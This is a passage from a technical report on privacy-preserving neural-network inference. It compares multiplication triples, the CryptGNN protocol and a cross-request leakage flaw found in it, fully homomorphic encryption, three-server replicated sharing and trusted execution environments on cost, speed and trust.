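To multiply an input *X* by the weights *W*, the servers open *X* − *A* and *W* − *B*, where *A* and *B* are masks. *W* is the same for every request, so the servers can keep *B*, open *W* − *B* once and store the result. *X* changes with each request, and a mask must never cover two different secrets, so each request needs a new *A* and a new *C*, the product of *A* and *B*.

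For the BERT product of a 128×768 matrix and a 768×768 matrix, this removes three quarters of the triple:

| | New triple for each request | *B* kept |
|---|---|---|
| New entries of *A* | 98,304 | 98,304 |
| New entries of *B* | 589,824 | 0 |
| New entries of *C* | 98,304 | 98,304 |
| Total | 786,432 | 196,608 |
| Numbers each server sends to open the masks | 688,128 | 98,304 |

Each server needs 170 megabytes of new shares per request for all of BERT-base's weight products, the same amount the client stores in DELPHI. The other 680 megabytes stay on disk for as long as the model is in use. The query, key and value products in each attention layer have the same input, so one *A* can mask it for all three, which saves another 19 megabytes.

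Reusing *B* doesn't reduce the computation, because each new *A* needs a new *C*, which still takes 75.5 million multiplications for this one product, with or without HE. It doesn't reduce a dealer's traffic either, because the servers already expand *B* from seeds and the dealer sends only corrections for *C*.

The provider needs a new *B* whenever it retrains the model. If it kept the old one, the servers would open *W* − *B* for two different versions of *W*, and subtracting one opened value from the other would reveal exactly how every weight had changed.

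A fixed factor also makes silent generation easier, because the servers can avoid the slower ring-LPN method. Silent OT multiplies a long list of pseudorandom bits by one secret offset Δ, and the same construction works with whole numbers in place of bits. The products in *A*·*B* have this form, because every entry in the first column of *A* multiplies the same 768 numbers in the first row of *B*. One server can use its share of that row as Δ, and the other gets a pseudorandom first column for its share of *A* that is long enough for many requests. The remaining columns work the same way.

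Silent generation would still have to produce a 64-bit pseudorandom number for every scalar multiplication, or about 600 megabytes for each of the two cross terms in the BERT product. HE sends only 5 megabytes for the same product, so silent generation could save little traffic, and any advantage would have to come from shorter computing time.

### How CryptGNN stretches one set of triples

A graph neural network works on data such as molecules or payment networks, represented as nodes with numerical features, connected by edges. In each layer, the model adds up the features of each node's neighbours, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and applies an activation function. CryptGNN runs such a model on several outside servers, which hold shares of the weights and of the clients' graphs.

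Sen and colleagues run homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer once per client, to avoid both using a dealer and repeating the cryptography for every request. They assume that all but one of the semi-honest servers may collude, and that these servers may also work with the model owner to read a client's graph, or with a planted client to steal the weights or read other clients' data.

For a matrix product, the steps are:

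1. The servers use HE or OT to make one matrix triple for each linear layer. *A* has as many rows as the largest graph has nodes.
2. For each request, the servers draw public coefficients from a shared pseudorandom function. Each new row of *A* is a combination of all the old rows with these coefficients, and each new row of *C* is the same combination of the old rows of *C*.
3. The servers use the new *A* and *C* with the old *B*, and they reuse the opened *W* − *B*.

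The new triple is valid because matrix multiplication is linear. Each old row of *C* equals the matching row of *A* times *B*, so twice the first row of *C* plus three times the second equals the same combination of *A*'s rows, times *B*. The coefficients are public, so each server can do the second step on its own shares without sending a message. The work grows with the square of the number of nodes.

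In activation functions, both numbers being multiplied change with every request, so neither mask can stay fixed. For these products, Sen and colleagues use a second kind of sharing, in which the shares multiply to the secret instead of adding up to it. Each server draws its own random *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ and computes *c*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. The product of all the *c*ᵢ equals the product of all the *a*ᵢ times the product of all the *b*ᵢ, so the servers hold a valid triple without exchanging anything.

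The triple protocol needs additive shares, so the servers convert their existing shares to that form. Beforehand, they prepare random numbers *R*, shared in both forms. To convert *a*, they open the ratio *α* = *a*/*R*, and each server multiplies its additive share of *R* by *α*. If *a* is 6 and *R* is 3 with additive shares 1 and 2, the servers open 2 and get shares 2 and 4, which add to 6. The conversion takes one round of messages.

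Each multiplication needs three such numbers, one each for *a*, *b* and *c*. The servers prepare a list exactly long enough for one request and shift it by three places for each new request, so a given multiplication gets a different *R* each time. According to Sen and colleagues, a list made for *m* multiplications supports *m* requests.

### What the reuse saves

Sen and colleagues timed the whole process on FAUST, a set of 100 body scans stored as graphs with 6,890 nodes and 41,328 edges each. With three servers, the client's preparation took about 0.9 seconds, making the triples took 7.5 seconds, and the online phase took 23.1 seconds. If the triples serve every later request from the same client, making them adds 7.5 seconds to the first request only.

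The CryptGNN paper also compares its system with a version of the same model built on CrypTen, which gets its triples from a third party. The comparison leaves out CryptGNN's triple generation, on the grounds that it happens only once per client. If the servers had to make new triples for every request, a FAUST request would take 31.5 seconds instead of 24, or about 31% longer. The difference could be larger in practice, because the tests ran the servers as separate processes on one desktop processor, while real servers would have to send the HE or OT traffic over a network.

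Most of CryptGNN's advantage over CrypTen comes from the step where nodes add up their neighbours' features, and CryptGNN would keep this gain even if it made fresh triples for every request. The CrypTen version multiplies by a table with a row and a column for every node, while CryptGNN processes a list of edges. On artificial graphs with about 20,000 nodes, each server sent 82 megabytes with CryptGNN and 6.1 gigabytes with CrypTen. Linear layers, by contrast, ran at most about 1.5 times as fast as in CrypTen, and a sigmoid function took almost the same time in both.

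### How two requests become linked

The servers in CryptGNN know the coefficients, so they also know how the mask in one request relates to the mask in the next. To show the problem with a single number, suppose *A* is 7, the coefficient is 2 in the first request and 3 in the second, and the client's inputs are 10 and 20.

| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Private input | 10 | 20 |
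| Coefficient | 2 | 3 |
| Mask | 14 | 21 |
| Opened value | −4 | −1 |

Each server knows the coefficients and the opened values. It multiplies the first opened value by 3 and the second by 2, then subtracts:

3·(−4) − 2·(−1) = −10.

The masks cancel because 3·14 = 2·21, leaving the same combination of the private inputs, 3·10 − 2·20, which is also −10. The server has learned an exact relation between two secrets without knowing *A*. If it ever finds out that the first input was 10, it can compute that the second was 20.

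The same thing happens with matrices. Let *A* have *N* rows, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be the tables of coefficients for two requests. The servers open

*D*₁ = *X*₁ − *M*₁·*A* and *D*₂ = *X*₂ − *M*₂·*A*.

Every node in a client's graph uses one combination of the *N* rows. While the client's requests have no more than *N* nodes in total, the combinations are usually linearly independent, and the masks then hide the client's private rows. With one more node, some weighting of the combinations makes *A* cancel, as 3 and −2 did above. Applying that weighting to the opened values gives a known combination of the client's private rows. Each further node adds another relation among those rows for every feature.

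A graph of the maximum size uses all *N* rows at once, so leakage starts with the second such request. If *M*₁ has an inverse, each server can compute

*D*₂ − *M*₂·*M*₁⁻¹·*D*₁ = *X*₂ − *M*₂·*M*₁⁻¹·*X*₁.

Anyone who knows the first graph's features can then work out those of the second and every later request. For example, a drug company might publish one molecule and keep the others secret. FAUST is this worst case because all its graphs have 6,890 nodes. The second scan gives each server 6,890 relations for each of the three input features, and more for the values inside the network.

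The masks last longer when the graphs are smaller. In one of the protein datasets that Sen and colleagues used, the largest graph has 600 nodes and the average one has 39, so the masks would last for about 15 requests. But the servers could handle the same 15 requests by handing out the rows of *A* one at a time, so combining rows doesn't add any usable masks.

A server might be able to recover both inputs without already knowing one of them. The private values are small relative to the 64-bit range, and only a few sets of small values can satisfy a relation with random 64-bit coefficients. Lattice reduction, a standard method for finding small solutions to such equations, could probably recover both inputs if the largest graph has a few dozen nodes, but probably not if it has thousands.

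### The same problem in the activation functions

The element-wise protocol has the same weakness, and it is easier to exploit. After the conversion, the mask *a* equals *α*·*R*, and every server knows *α* because the servers opened it. If another request reuses *R* with a new ratio *α*′, its mask is *α*′·*R*. The ratios act as the public coefficients, so the table above also describes this protocol when *R* = 7 and the ratios are 2 and 3.

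The list contains only enough numbers for one request, so the second request must reuse all of them. Shifting the list by three places changes which two values share an *R*. A server still learns an exact relation between an input in the first request and an input in the second, but the two inputs now belong to neighbouring multiplications instead of the same one.

Here each relation involves only two unknown numbers, so a server can solve it by trial. If the values lie between −8 and 8 and have 16 fractional bits, each has about a million possibilities. The server tries every possibility for the first number and computes what the second would have to be. A wrong guess gives a second number that looks like a random 64-bit value, which has about a one in 2^44 chance of falling in the permitted range. Over a million guesses, the server will almost certainly find only the true pair. It can then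 compute *R* and unmask every later value that uses it.

This also endangers the model. A planted client knows its own graph, so it knows the input to the first weight matrix. If it shares that input with a server that has recovered the values entering the activation function, the server can solve linear equations for the weights. Sen and colleagues' threat model includes this kind of collusion.

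Using each *R* only once would fix the leak, but three servers would then use three ordinary triples to produce one. Preparing one *R* in both forms takes an ordinary triple and some OT, and each multiplication needs three *R*s.

The number system causes a further difficulty. Sen and colleagues define the multiplicative shares as positive real numbers, but they invert them with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which works on integers. Modulo 2^64, only odd numbers have inverses, so every mask would be odd, and the opened value *x* − *a* would reveal the lowest bit of *x*, even in the first request.

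### Where the proof falls short

Sen and colleagues give a security proof intended to cover clients who send many requests. They start from the correct lemma that a public combination of shared secrets stays hidden as long as one server's share is unknown. They then argue that the opened *X* − *A*′ looks random because nobody knows the new mask *A*′, and that using a new *A*′ for each request prevents the servers from comparing inputs.

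The second conclusion doesn't follow. Each *A*′ looks random by itself, but two of them together don't, because they come from the same rows through known coefficients. The servers see all of a client's requests, so a proof would have to show that everything they see, taken together, could be produced without the private inputs. The cancellation above makes that impossible once the rows run out. The argument for the element-wise protocol has the same gap. It relies on each request using a different *R* for a given multiplication, but another multiplication has already used that *R*.

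The version published at CCS 2025, a major security conference, has the same protocols and proof as the preprint. In February 2026, the preprint's listing still showed only the original September 2025 version, and no erratum or published reply seems to have appeared. *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) cites CryptGNN for a different feature, its proposal that clients choose which neighbours to sample because they already know the graph. CryptGNN's code is public as *CryptGNN Software* (2025), so anyone can test whether it leaks as the written protocol does.

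Other published protocols have turned out to be insecure. In 2023, a leading security conference accepted Bicoptor, a family of three-party protocols for activation functions. Its designers claimed that no single party could break the protocols, but Xu, Li and Hu's *Breaking Bicoptor from S&P 2023 Based on Practical Secret Recovery Attack* showed how to recover the secrets. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* reports an attack on Trident and Fantastic Four, two protocols designed to withstand a malicious party, and proposes fixes. It also warns that new protocols keep adopting the vulnerable construction.

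### Adding errors to the combinations

Silent generation also produces long masks from public combinations of a short list of random values. This is secure under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption because the parties add errors that the other side doesn't know.

In the earlier example, suppose the second mask has an error of 5, so it is 26 instead of 21. The servers then open 20 − 26 = −6. The same calculation as before gives 3·(−4) − 2·(−6) = 0, while the true relation between the inputs is −10. A server that doesn't know about the error can't tell that the result is wrong.

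CryptGNN's matrix protocol could use the same protection. With *S* as a matrix that is zero except for a few random errors, the new triple would be

*A*′ = *M*·*A* + *S* and *C*′ = *M*·*C* + *S*·*B*.

The servers would have to obtain shares of *S*·*B* without revealing where the errors are. The trees from silent OT do this when one factor is fixed, because each server knows the positions of its own errors and the other server holds its share of *B* as the offset. Adding the errors turns the protocol into the silent generation with a fixed factor described above, so one setup can serve many requests. Each request then takes more computation than CryptGNN's simple combinations, because the trees have to cover every row.

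The larger the original *A*, the smaller the share of rows that need errors. A relation between requests usually combines one more row than *A* has, and it is exact only if none of those rows contains an error. With the 6,890 rows of a FAUST triple, errors in about 1% of the rows would reduce the chance of an exact relation to about one in 2^100. With the 128 rows of a BERT triple, the same chance would require errors in about 42% of the rows, and the servers would save little compared with making a fresh triple. Starting from a much larger *A* that covers many requests would be better. These figures are based on only the simplest attack. Kim and colleagues found better attacks on LPN, so a real system would need a wider margin.

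## Whether to use triples at all

A provider can avoid triples in three ways. It can run the whole model on encrypted data, which takes far more computing power. It can split the data among three servers instead of two, which requires a third independent operator. Or it can run the model on unencrypted data inside hardware that its own staff can't look into, which requires clients to trust the chip manufacturer.

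### Running the whole model on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the client encrypts its input, and the provider's server runs every layer on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer. The server keeps the weights unencrypted, and only the client holds the decryption key. There is no second server to collude with, and the client can disconnect while it waits.

With FHE, the client must send the server evaluation keys in advance. These contain encrypted versions of the client's secret key, and the server needs them to rotate a ciphertext or multiply two ciphertexts. One set works for any number of requests, because fresh randomness in each encryption masks the input, and the evaluation keys play no part in that. FHE therefore needs only one preparation per client, as CryptGNN was meant to, without linking one request to the next.

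When two parties make triples with HE, each ciphertext goes through only one multiplication before its owner decrypts it. Running a whole model under HE takes a long chain of multiplications, and noise builds up along the way. Before the noise grows large enough to corrupt the message, the server has to run bootstrapping, which evaluates the decryption formula under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a ciphertext of the same message with room for more multiplications. Bootstrapping usually takes up most of the running time.

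The server is also limited to addition and multiplication, so it has to replace ReLU and softmax with polynomials. Subtracting the largest score in each softmax row would require finding it through many rounds of comparisons, each with its own bootstrapping. The BERT program that Huang and colleagues tested subtracts a constant instead, which lowers accuracy by 0.2% to 0.4%.

In their comparison of triples, FSS keys and FHE on the same machines, FHE took 1.7 seconds for ResNet-20 and 4 seconds for BERT-Tiny, a two-layer version of BERT, on one A6000 graphics card. These times don't depend on the network, and for a single request FHE was faster than either alternative on all three wide-area networks.

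Larger models are much slower. Huang and colleagues estimated 149 seconds for BERT-base and 164 for ResNet-50. They had to estimate because the largest layers didn't fit in the card's 48 gigabytes of memory. BERT-base would need about 112 gigabytes and ResNet-50 about 228. Moving ciphertexts back and forth to ordinary memory could make BERT-base 30 times slower.

For a single BERT-base request on the slowest network, FHE is the fastest of the three at 149 seconds, compared with 243 for triples and 301 for FSS keys, both including preparation. On a link of one gigabyte per second with the same delay, FSS is by far the fastest. FHE falls behind with many requests. On that faster link, using triples with a batch of 128 processes about 20 times as many requests per second as FHE, which had no memory left for batching.

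At the prices Huang and colleagues use, 149 seconds on a GPU machine costs about 15 cents, less than half the price of sending one request's FSS keys. However, FHE used the most energy in nearly every setting. A card drawing 250 watts for 149 seconds uses about 37,000 joules.

FHE software has also become much faster. In 2026, a program running on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, averaged 7 seconds per BERT-base input by processing 256 inputs together. Huang and colleagues measured about the same rate for triples on the one-gigabyte link, but with an older card. All 256 inputs have to be encrypted under the same key, so this suits a company with many documents better than a service with many small clients.

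Faster chips should help FHE more than the other methods, since networks improve more slowly. In a projection by Huang and colleagues, FHE still struggles to match the online time of FSS even when computing improves 100 times as much as communication. When preparation time is included, however, FSS soon becomes the slowest of the three.

### A language model under FHE

A language model is a harder test than BERT because it has to run again for every token it produces. On November 30, 2026, Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, entirely under FHE. According to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), the system uses eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, starts answering within five seconds and produces about two tokens per second. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 295 seconds just to process a 128-token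 prompt for a model of this size on eight H100s, an older chip.

The traffic is much lower than is typical of multiparty computation. Belfort's *Current limitations* puts it at about half a megabyte per request, almost all of it the encrypted prompt, or 1.4 megabytes if the client receives a 100-token answer as it is produced. Lu and colleagues' two-party system sent 6.4 gigabytes for one BERT-base request.

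The public demo doesn't protect its users' data, however. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the demo can decrypt it. Belfort advises people to enter only test data. Users share a key because each secret key needs its own evaluation keys, which take up about 45 gigabytes of storage. The method itself doesn't require a shared key, and testers have already run the system with their own.

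With individual keys, each client would have to upload the 45 gigabytes once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second. The provider would need 45 terabytes of storage for a thousand clients. The upload is large for someone who asks one question, but small for a hospital that sends requests every day. BERT-base's FSS keys would total more than 45 gigabytes by the third request.

Bel-0 currently serves one request at a time, accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens (about a paragraph), and can't handle follow-up questions. De Poorter suggests using it to summarise or classify documents, but most documents are longer than 128 tokens. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about 3.6 cents for a 100-token answer.

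FHE also doesn't prove that the server ran the right model. The server can't read the prompt, but it could run a smaller model and return a valid encryption of a worse answer. Llama's weights are public, so Belfort doesn't need to hide them from its users. A provider with a private model would have to add extra noise to its replies to protect its weights, as in HE triple generation.

### Three servers and no triples

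Two servers need triples because neither holds both factors of the cross terms. Replicated secret sharing solves this by giving each server more than one share. The owner splits *x* into three shares that add up to *x*. Server 0 gets *x*₀ and *x*₁, server 1 gets *x*₁ and *x*₂, and server 2 gets *x*₂ and *x*₀. Each server lacks one share, so it learns nothing about *x* on its own.

If *y* is shared in the same way, the product *xy* has nine terms, and for each of them some server holds both factors:

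- Server 0 computes *x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₀*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₀.
- Server 1 computes *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₂ + *x*₂*y*₁.
- Server 2 computes *x*₂*y*₂ + *x*₂*y*₀ + *x*₀*y*₂.

To multiply 7 by 9 modulo 256, the owners might split 7 into 150, 60 and 53, and 9 into 30, 100 and 135. The servers then get 52, 200 and 67, which add up to 319, or 63 modulo 256.

Each server now holds one share of the product but needs two for the next multiplication, so it masks its share and sends it to one neighbour. Without the mask, server 0 would receive 200 from server 1, subtract 60·100, which it can compute itself, and be left with an equation linking the two shares it isn't supposed to know.

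The masks have to add up to zero so that they don't change the result. Each pair of servers agrees on a short seed once and expands it into pseudorandom numbers. For every multiplication, each server adds the next number from one of its two seeds and subtracts the next number from the other. Suppose the seed of servers 0 and 1 yields 40, that of servers 1 and 2 yields 90, and that of servers 2 and 0 yields 201. Modulo 256, the masks are 40 − 201 = 95, 90 − 40 = 50 and 201 − 90 = 111, which add up to zero. The masked shares are 147, 250 and 178, which still add up to 63 modulo 256.

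Each server sends one number per multiplication, instead of the two that the triple protocol needs. The only preparation is setting up three seeds, which work for all later requests because each multiplication draws new numbers from them. In a matrix product, a server can add up its local products first and send one number for each entry of the result. For the 128×768 by 768×768 BERT product, each server sends 98,304 numbers. Two servers using a triple each send the same amount online if they reuse the mask on the weights, but they have to make the triple first. Each of the three servers does about two ordinary matrix multiplications on unencrypted integers.

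Each server sends about 85 megabytes for all of BERT-base's weight products. Each server also sends one bit per AND gate, so the comparisons in softmax add another 37 megabytes. Server 0 can add *x*₀ and *x*₁ itself, which leaves only two numbers for the carry circuit to add. The circuit still takes several rounds, so a long distance between the servers slows it down as much as it would with triples.

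The drawback is that any two servers together hold all three shares. As with a dealer, there are three pairs that could break privacy by colluding, but here two servers could recover the model just by adding up the shares of the weights they store. Unlike a dealer, the third operator also has to stay online and keep a fast connection. The Danish sugar-beet auction had three operators with different interests, but a provider would have to find such operators for a service that runs all year.

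This protocol assumes semi-honest servers because, as in the two-server protocol, a malicious server can alter the result unnoticed. A common defence is to check each product against a triple, so the protocol needs triples again. But the servers can make them with the same three-server multiplication, without HE or OT. That probably explains part of the honest-majority protocol's large lead in the MobileNet comparison that Yuan and colleagues cite.

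### Running the model inside isolated hardware

The most direct way to avoid triples is to compute on the plain data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), isolated hardware of the kind that can also act as a dealer. OpenAI began testing a service of this kind, Private Inference, with a few customers on November 25, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that it works with the company's most powerful models. Cohere and smaller companies such as Tinfoil offer similar services. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) that OpenAI's product is still an alpha version and has no published price.

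Before sending any data, the client needs evidence that it is really talking to isolated hardware. It gets this through attestation:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
2. The client, or a service it relies on, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
3. The client encrypts its prompt under a key that exists only inside the isolated environment.
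4. The model runs on the decrypted prompt, and the answer leaves the environment encrypted.

The GPU does its arithmetic on ordinary numbers, so the model needs no polynomial approximations or retraining. According to NVIDIA, the delay on its Blackwell GPUs comes from the extra work of launching each task securely, which affects small tasks most, and from the slower, encrypted connection between processor and GPU. Tinfoil (2026) finds that the overhead also depends on the software. Programs that NVIDIA has tuned for this mode lose less speed than vLLM, a popular program that NVIDIA hasn't tuned for it.

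Isolated hardware also makes it easier to check for misuse. OpenAI combines the service with automated safety checks that don't show its staff the underlying content. Under FHE or secret sharing, a provider would have to run those checks on hidden data too, and each check would require another private computation.

In return, the client has to trust the chip manufacturer, the attestation service and the software inside the environment. A fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone independent has to read the code. Nawaz and colleagues' warnings about bugs, physical attacks and back doors are more serious here, because their enclaves ran only a small program on chips from several vendors. A service that runs a whole language model needs an inference program and GPU drivers inside the protected part, and it usually depends on one vendor's GPUs.

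A breach also reveals more when the enclave runs the model, because it then holds the prompt, the answer and the weights in readable form, while an enclave that only makes triples holds masks. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could also sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine, and clients would send their data to it. With either kind of enclave, the provider or its cloud host has possession of the machine.

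If the environment erases each prompt and the keys that protected it, an attacker who breaks in later would find neither. A dealer's old seeds, by contrast, remain a risk.

### Trust, time and who pays

| Method | Time per request | Privacy depends on | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples from a dealer, two servers (Huang and colleagues, 2026) | BERT-base: 187 s alone, 7 s each in a batch of 128 | No two of the servers and the dealer colluding | Provider: two servers, a dealer and the traffic between them |
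| FSS keys from a dealer, two servers (Huang and colleagues, 2026) | BERT-base: 55 s alone, 24 s each in a batch of 128 | The same | The same, with about 17 GB of keys per request |
| FHE on one GPU (Huang and colleagues, 2026) | BERT-base: 149 s (estimate) | The encryption and the client's own device | Provider: the GPU, with little traffic |
| Client and provider with HE and OT (Lu and colleagues, 2025) | BERT-base: 153 s | The cryptography and the client's own device | Both: a 64-core machine each, and 6.4 GB of traffic |
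| FHE on eight GPUs (Bel-0, November 2026) | Llama 3.1 8B: under 5 s to start, then about 2 tokens per second | The encryption and the client's own device, once each client has its own key | Provider: eight GPUs. Client: a 45 GB upload, once |
| Replicated sharing, three servers (calculated) | BERT-base: at least 1 s at 1 Gbit/s | No two of the three servers colluding | Provider: three servers, each sending at least 120 MB |
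| Isolated hardware (OpenAI, November 2026) | Not published | The chip manufacturer, the software and the physical security of the machine | Provider: GPUs with some overhead, with little traffic |

Only the first three rows are comparable. They come from the same type of machine and include preparation. The two-server methods use a link of one gigabyte per second with a 70-millisecond delay. Even among these rows, the FHE figure is an estimate for one GPU with a simplified softmax, while the other two use two GPUs. Lu and colleagues used processors without GPUs on a fast local network, and Bel-0 runs a much larger model on much better hardware. The three-server figure covers only the time to send the data for the weight products and the softmax comparisons. The real time would be longer because it would also include computing, network delay and every other function.

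The provider pays the machine costs in most of these rows and would pass them on in its prices. In direct computation between client and provider, however, the client needs its own powerful machine and a good connection. FHE doesn't require either, so it better suits a clinic with an ordinary office computer, provided the model is small or the clinic can wait for results.

A provider can also combine the methods by running each of three servers in isolated hardware from a different manufacturer. Two operators who want to pool their shares then have to break into two different products first. Most of the extra cost comes from the third server and the traffic, because the hardware adds little delay to integer arithmetic.
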